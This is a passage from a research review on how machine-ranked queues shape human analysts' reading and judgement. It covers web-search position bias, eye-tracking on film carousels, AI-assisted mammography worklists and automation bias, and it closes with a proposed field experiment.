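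Stopping early was risky because later reports corrected earlier ones. Just after the accident, news reports said the Cluster programme would end. A month later, one satellite seemed likely to be rebuilt, and after seven months the plan was to rebuild all four. Analyst 6 opened seven reports but none of the updates, and said in the briefing that the programme was over.

Analyst 6 was nevertheless "very confident", on the grounds that everybody agreed, and expected nothing new from the remaining reports, judging by their titles. The briefing contained three inaccurate statements, the most of any analyst. One of the reports that analyst 6 had opened contradicted part of the explanation for the accident, but the analyst showed no sign of noticing. Opening a report therefore does not guarantee that an analyst will read it closely enough to notice a conflict.

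Ranking by relevance might not solve the problem of outdated information. An early report that the programme was ending and a later one that it would continue could match the query equally well. The titles often did not reveal such updates either, because the fate of the satellites was a minor theme in most reports.

### More reading and fewer mistakes

Patterson and colleagues divided the analysts by whether they relied on any of the nine best reports. The four who relied on at least one spent an average of 78 minutes and opened 22 reports, compared with 32 minutes and 7 reports for the four who relied on none. The researchers think persistence best explains the difference.

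According to the article's abstract, analysts who made no inaccurate statements spent longer and read more than those who made some. This is roughly right, but the two groups compared do not match that description. Analyst 8 made no inaccurate statements, despite spending only 27 minutes and relying on none of the best reports. The 1999 report also attributes one error to analyst 7, but its summary table and the article list none for that analyst.

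The link between reading and accuracy still holds after these corrections. The three analysts who certainly made errors opened four to seven reports each, while the others opened at least twelve. The more persistent group also covered somewhat more of the 20 topics that the researchers checked. The article gives this group's average number of accurate statements as 11, but the figures for its four members average 9, compared with 7.5 for the other group.

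Persistence may not have caused the better results. The researchers found no significant differences in search skill, experience or prior knowledge, but a comparison of four people with four others could easily miss a real difference. Analyst 7 already knew that the guidance software had failed, so he searched for "software" and "guidance". His list of 66 reports contained seven of the nine best. Analysts may also spend longer because they have found reports worth reading. The 1999 report describes the statistics as only suggestive.

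Patterson and colleagues suggest that a machine could help by pointing out reports that are likely to be good, although they doubt it could reliably find them all. Possible clues include a report's source, its length and how often other people have opened it. The last clue could create the same feedback loop as learning from clicks, since people might open a report only because it is near the top of a list.

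### Why these studies cannot isolate rank

In the Ariane study, each analyst wrote their own query and could sort the results. The researchers observed how analysts used their lists but did not show different analysts the same reports in different orders, so they could not tell whether an analyst overlooked a good report because of its position in the list, its title or a decision to stop.

Freitas and colleagues' evidence from Microsoft's security queue has a similar limitation, because the new system changed both which incidents reached the top and where they appeared on the screen.

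## How far do the web-search findings carry over to an analyst's queue?

Some assumptions from web search fail on other websites. In an eye-tracking study of people choosing films on a Netflix-like site, participants still started near the top and worked down, but four more specific assumptions, taken or adapted from research on simpler lists, didn't hold. An analyst's queue differs from a search page in more ways than a film site does. Analysts who can skip items probably also favour the top, but there is little reason to expect the same attention curve.

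### Choosing a film

The film site used carousels, which are rows of items that people can swipe sideways, each row with a title such as "Comedy". The recordings come from *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, 2025), the first eye-tracking dataset for carousel pages. In the part relevant here, 87 people in Bratislava and Amsterdam each chose one film from each of 30 screens. Every screen had ten rows in random order. Each row held 15 films, most popular first, and showed five at a time. *Riding the Carousel* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) and *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) both analysed these recordings, so the two papers count as one experiment.

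On a page of search results, attention fades downwards and to the right from the top left corner. The same was mostly true here for the films visible before swiping. People looked at the first film in the top row on 91% of screens and at the first film in the sixth row on 57%. After swiping a row, though, they read it from right to left. The swipe button was on the right, and people tended to look next at the film that slid to where they were already looking.

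People looked at the title of the top row of films on only 26% of screens. When they looked at a row, they started with its title between 2% and 15% of the time, depending on the row, although designers expect people to read the title before looking at the films. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues point out that people may have noticed some titles in their peripheral vision.

Some click models also assume that a person who clicks an item hasn't looked at anything beyond it. On these pages, people had almost always looked at the films to the right of the one they chose, up to the edge of the visible group.

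The fourth assumption matters most for queues. In the simplest click model, position has no effect on a click once a person has seen the item. The order of the rows was random, so under this model films in the top row should have been clicked no more often, once seen, than films in the sixth. People clicked on 3.3% of the films they looked at in the top row and 2.1% in the sixth, based on adding up Kang and colleagues' counts for the first five films in each row. The difference was statistically significant in two of the five columns.

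Kang and colleagues compare this to trust bias, but it could also happen without anyone trusting the order, because people chose only one film per screen. Suppose half of them look at just ten films, all in the top two rows, the other half look at 50 films across all ten rows, and everyone picks one of the films they looked at at random. A film in the top row is chosen by 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, or 6% of those who see it. A film in the sixth row is seen only by people in the second group, and 2% of them choose it. Everyone also saw the same 30 screens, so a few unusually attractive films in the top row could account for some of the gap.

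People still generally worked from the top down when the layout changed, and they rarely skipped a row. The finer patterns depended on where the buttons were and how the page moved. A security console with filters, severity labels and several panels may have its own patterns too.

### Nine differences between a search page and a queue

The table compares each condition with a casual web search. The directions are mostly inferences, and the last column rates the evidence for them.

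| Condition | Looking at lower items | Deference to the machine's order | Stopping | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every relevant item matters | More | Probably less | Later | Fair, mostly from surveys |
| Analysts must open every item | All items | Can still reduce scrutiny | Only at the end | Good on missed matches, fair on time |
| Scores appear beside items | Less where scores are low | Probably more | Sooner once scores drop | Mixed |
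| Time limits | Less | Probably more | Sooner | Weak |
| Quotas for closing items | More | Probably more | Later, with less time per item | Weak |
| The queue refills | Less | Unclear | No natural end | Fair for expert readers, none for analysts |
| Important items are rare | Less | More dismissals near the bottom | Sooner | Good for rarity, weak for ranked lists |
| Feedback is late or absent | Less over time | More, because errors go unnoticed | Unclear | Weak |
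| Analysts are accountable | More, if they feel it | Probably less | Later | Mixed |

People who need every relevant result should read further down a list, and healthcare information specialists do report examining far more results than casual searchers. The foraging rule also implies deeper reading, since an analyst with one fixed queue has no better list to move to. Yet the intelligence analysts in the Ariane study opened only a small part of their lists. They had to answer a question, and could stop once they thought they had the answer. Someone clearing security alerts has less reason to stop, because finding one attack doesn't show whether the next alert is another.

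### When people must open every item

Even when readers have to examine everything, they can spend less time on items that a machine has marked as probably harmless. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 breast screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and could choose whether to use software that tagged unsuspicious examinations as "normal" in their worklist. Radiologists using it spent an average of 39 seconds on the tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others.

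The tagged examinations may have been easier. The researchers couldn't measure reading times without the software, so the figures don't show how much time the tag saved.

The cancer counts weakly suggest that radiologists looked less closely at examinations the software tagged normal. When at least one radiologist used the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither used it, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect which examinations radiologists chose to read with the software, and they may have switched to another program when something looked suspicious. They sent almost the same share of examinations for discussion with colleagues in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), which is some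 evidence against careless reading.

In the fingerprint experiment, which gives better evidence on errors, examiners missed about as many matches lower down the list as at the top. Requiring people to open every item may therefore prevent most deference to the ranking in their final judgements, even if they spend less time on some items.

### Displayed scores and responsibility

*Check the box!* reports an experiment on scores and responsibility in hiring. Ninety-three people, nearly all students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings, overrating two applicants and underrating one. Participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' details.

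Some participants saw one overall score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single score spent less time on the opening page (106 seconds versus 181 for the first job), but they checked the details about as much and chose about as well, averaging 4.2 correct applicants out of five versus 4.3. A single score may therefore speed up the first look at a list without making people check less.

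Telling people they were responsible had no detectable effect either. The researchers told one group that the law required them to verify the ratings and that they would have to explain their choices. These participants felt more responsible, but they checked no more than the control group and chose no better. A separate group, warned that the system could make mistakes, opened more detail pages for the first job (15 instead of 8), but also chose no better. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so they had little room to improve.

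Other experiments on accountability have had conflicting results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in simulated flights didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an automated aid. They made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80%, but accountability removed this difference.

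Accountability probably matters too. Analysts who have to justify each conclusion have a reason to read carefully, while those who only have to show that they followed procedure can point to the machine's order. The second group may be less likely to be blamed for ignoring the bottom of the queue than for skipping something at the top.

### Deadlines, refilling queues and missing feedback

Deadlines and quotas could have opposite effects on how far people read. A deadline leaves less time to reach the lower items. A quota for closing items rewards people for opening more items, spending less time on each, and picking the quick ones first. The loan officers in the Indian experiment were less influenced by the previous case when their pay depended on being right, so what a quota rewards may matter as much as its size. This evidence doesn't show whether pressure makes rank more influential.

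Expert readers favour the top of lists that refill with new items. In the astrophysics lists that Haque and Ginsparg studied, the median number of citations fell over the first five places and was flat after the seventh. Only part of that fall came from authors competing for the top places.

A refilling queue can also leave low-ranked items unread indefinitely. Suppose 100 alerts arrive each day, with a similar spread of scores, and analysts clear the 60 with the highest scores. The other 40 rank below 60 new alerts every day after that, so nobody ever opens them, even if every analyst works as instructed.

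Sorting by date would leave different items unread. Haque and Ginsparg found that roughly 75% of mathematicians and 85% of computer scientists who read arXiv's daily lists on the web used a page that reversed the standard order, putting the last paper at the top.

Rare targets make the lower part of a queue harder still, because the prevalence effect should be strongest there.

Web searchers usually learn within seconds that a page is useless, but analysts may wait months to learn the same about an item in their queue, or never find out. In the German study, the software also warned radiologists when they had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal. Eisemann and colleagues will need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether radiologists were right to reject some of those warnings.

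Seeing a system fail seems to make people more careful. *Check the box!* cites earlier experiments in which people who had experienced errors during training relied on the system less afterwards. Analysts who open only the top of a queue rarely see the ranking fail. They see that the top items are often important and learn nothing about the items below, so their confidence in the ranking can grow whether or not it is justified.

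### Two hundred reports, eight of them important

An invented queue shows how much each kind of loss could matter. It holds 200 reports, 8 of which are important. Four of these are in the top 30, two are at ranks 31 to 60 and two are below rank 60. An analyst has time to open 60 reports and normally recognizes 90% of the important ones among them. In some rows of the table, this falls to 60% for reports below rank 30 because the analyst gives them less scrutiny.

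| Reports opened | Recognition of important reports | Important reports found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 90% throughout | 5.4 |
| Top 60 | 90% to rank 30, then 60% | 4.8 |
| 60 at random | 90% throughout | 2.2 |
| All 200 | 90% throughout | 7.2 |
| All 200 | 90% to rank 30, then 60% | 6.0 |

An analyst who reads the top 60 reports with declining scrutiny misses an average of 3.2 important ones. Most of these, an average of 2, are missed because the analyst stops before reaching them. Another 0.6 are ordinary errors that the analyst would make at any rank, and 0.6 come from the reduced scrutiny.

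If the analyst had to open all 200 reports, ordinary errors would cause 0.8 of the 2.0 misses and reduced scrutiny the other 1.2. This requirement would lead to fewer misses, but the analyst would have to read over three times as many reports, and the main concern would become how well they read each one.

Following the ranking is still sensible here. Even though the analyst's scrutiny declines down the list, they find more than twice as many important reports as they would by opening 60 at random. An analyst who spread their attention evenly across the list to avoid position bias would do worse.

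### The case for following a good ranking

Breast screening provides strong evidence that using a machine's scores to divide people's attention can work. In the randomized Swedish MASAI trial, two radiologists read the examinations that software gave the highest score and one read the rest, instead of two reading everything. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, while radiologists did 44% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly.

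The German study's result was in the same direction, but the study wasn't randomized, and the research team included people from Vara, which makes the software. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers when at least one of them used the software (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

Sorting may not account for the whole benefit, because the Swedish radiologists also had the software's support while reading. In Germany, 204 of the 1,679 cancers in the software group were found after a radiologist called an examination normal and the software then issued a warning. Those warnings corrected human mistakes on examinations with high scores, which a worklist alone would not do.

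*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flying task in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced all but six of the events. Students with the monitor responded correctly to more events overall (88.7, compared with 83.7 for those without it), but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18.

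The students with the monitor knew that it could fail, and they underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Evidently, people can doubt a machine and still not check what it leaves out. But the students had to keep a moving target centred the whole time, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas a report in a queue stays available. The effect on analysts could therefore be much smaller.

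### What the ranking puts at the bottom

The harm from following a ranking depends on which items it puts below the point where people stop. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* simulated a rule that radiologists would read only examinations above a certain score. One cut-off reduced reading by 17% and excluded 1% of the cancers, while another reduced it by 47% and excluded 7%. About a quarter of the examinations in the test showed cancer, far more than in real screening, so the reduction in reading would be different in practice.

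Such tests can make a ranking look better than it is if people have already missed the hardest cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a scoring system on past screening records. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. It did not improve on the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening and doctors diagnosed before the next one, giving its highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% before. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no system could have caught them all.

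An organization that tests its queue against analysts' past findings could make the same mistake. Threats that nobody recognized would count as harmless, so a model would score better for ranking them low.

If the top 60 in the invented queue held only three of the eight important reports, the analyst would find 2.7 at best, hardly more than the 2.2 they would find by opening reports at random. The analyst couldn't tell from the queue that the top 60 had left out the other five, because three important reports among 60 could just as well mean a quiet day.

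An analyst could check the ranking by reading a few low-ranked reports at random. Suppose one of the two important reports at ranks 31 to 60 is at ranks 51 to 60. An analyst who reads the top 50 and ten random reports from the other 150 will find about 4.7 important reports instead of 5.4. Over 100 such days, the analyst would find about 70 fewer important reports, but about 18 of those found would be ones the ranking had placed too low. The organization could use those 18 to estimate how many more remain unread. Because the check means missing some important reports, it would make sense to sample less often once the ranking has proved reliable.

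### Which findings are likely to transfer?

The ratings below apply to analysts who work from a list that a machine has sorted.

| Finding from web search | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People look at high items more often than low ones | Likely, if they can skip items | The pattern also appears on film pages and in experts' lists of new papers |
| Attention falls by a particular amount at each rank | Unlikely | The curve changes with the layout and the task |
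| Attention drops at the edge of the screen | Likely | Scrolling takes effort in any list, though the edge may fall at a different rank |
| The strength of position bias depends on the task | Likely | Analysts' tasks differ at least as much as web searches do |
| People choose a worse item at the top over a better one below | Uncertain | Analysts can act on several items and don't have to choose one |
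| A high rank makes an item seem better | Uncertain | Rank had little effect on missed fingerprint matches, but reports may be more ambiguous |
| People leave after a few poor items | Uncertain | A searcher can try another query, while an analyst may have only one queue |
| People stop when they have enough | Likely for a question, unlikely for separate alerts | One good report can answer a question but can't settle whether another alert is an attack |

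The rating is least certain for the tendency of a high rank to make an item seem better. An intelligence report, unlike a pair of fingerprints, may be vague, incomplete or deliberately misleading, which leaves more room for a machine's ranking to influence the reader.

### An experiment with working analysts

A direct test would change only the rank of reports in a real queue and record separately whether analysts open each report, how long they spend on it and what they conclude. Neither Patterson and colleagues nor the security field studies changed rank alone in a real queue.

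Researchers could disguise old cases with known answers as new reports and add a few to analysts' normal work. A computer would randomly swap the places of two such reports, so that each appeared at rank 5 for some analysts and rank 45 for others. Swapping only old cases would avoid delaying a genuine warning. The researchers would also hide the scores on a random half of shifts, because an analyst who sees a score beside each report may be responding to the score instead of the rank.

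Each record would help identify a different problem. If analysts opened a report less often at rank 45 but treated it the same once opened, the main problem would be overlooking. If they opened it equally often but spent less time on it and missed more, the problem would be reduced scrutiny. If they spent the same time but dismissed it more often, they would probably be deferring to the rank. Eye trackers at a few desks could show whether analysts had noticed the reports they didn't open.

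Analysts who choose to open a report at rank 45 may have noticed something promising in its title, so comparing their conclusions with those of everyone who opened it at rank 5 could hide the effect of rank. On some randomly chosen shifts, analysts should therefore have to open every report. Those shifts would allow a fair comparison of time spent and conclusions across ranks, while normal shifts would show what analysts open when they have a choice.

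The number of readings needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If recognition of important reports fell from 90% at rank 5 to 60% at rank 45, about 32 readings at each rank would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fall from 90% to 85%, they would need about 690 at each rank. Twenty analysts who each read one important test report at each rank per shift would reach that number in 35 shifts. In practice, the researchers would need more readings, because those by the same person resemble one another.

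Analysts would have to know that some reports might be tests, but not which ones. They might read more carefully at first, as the Hamburg students apparently did when they had to rate every result, so the experiment should run long enough for the analysts to return to their usual habits.
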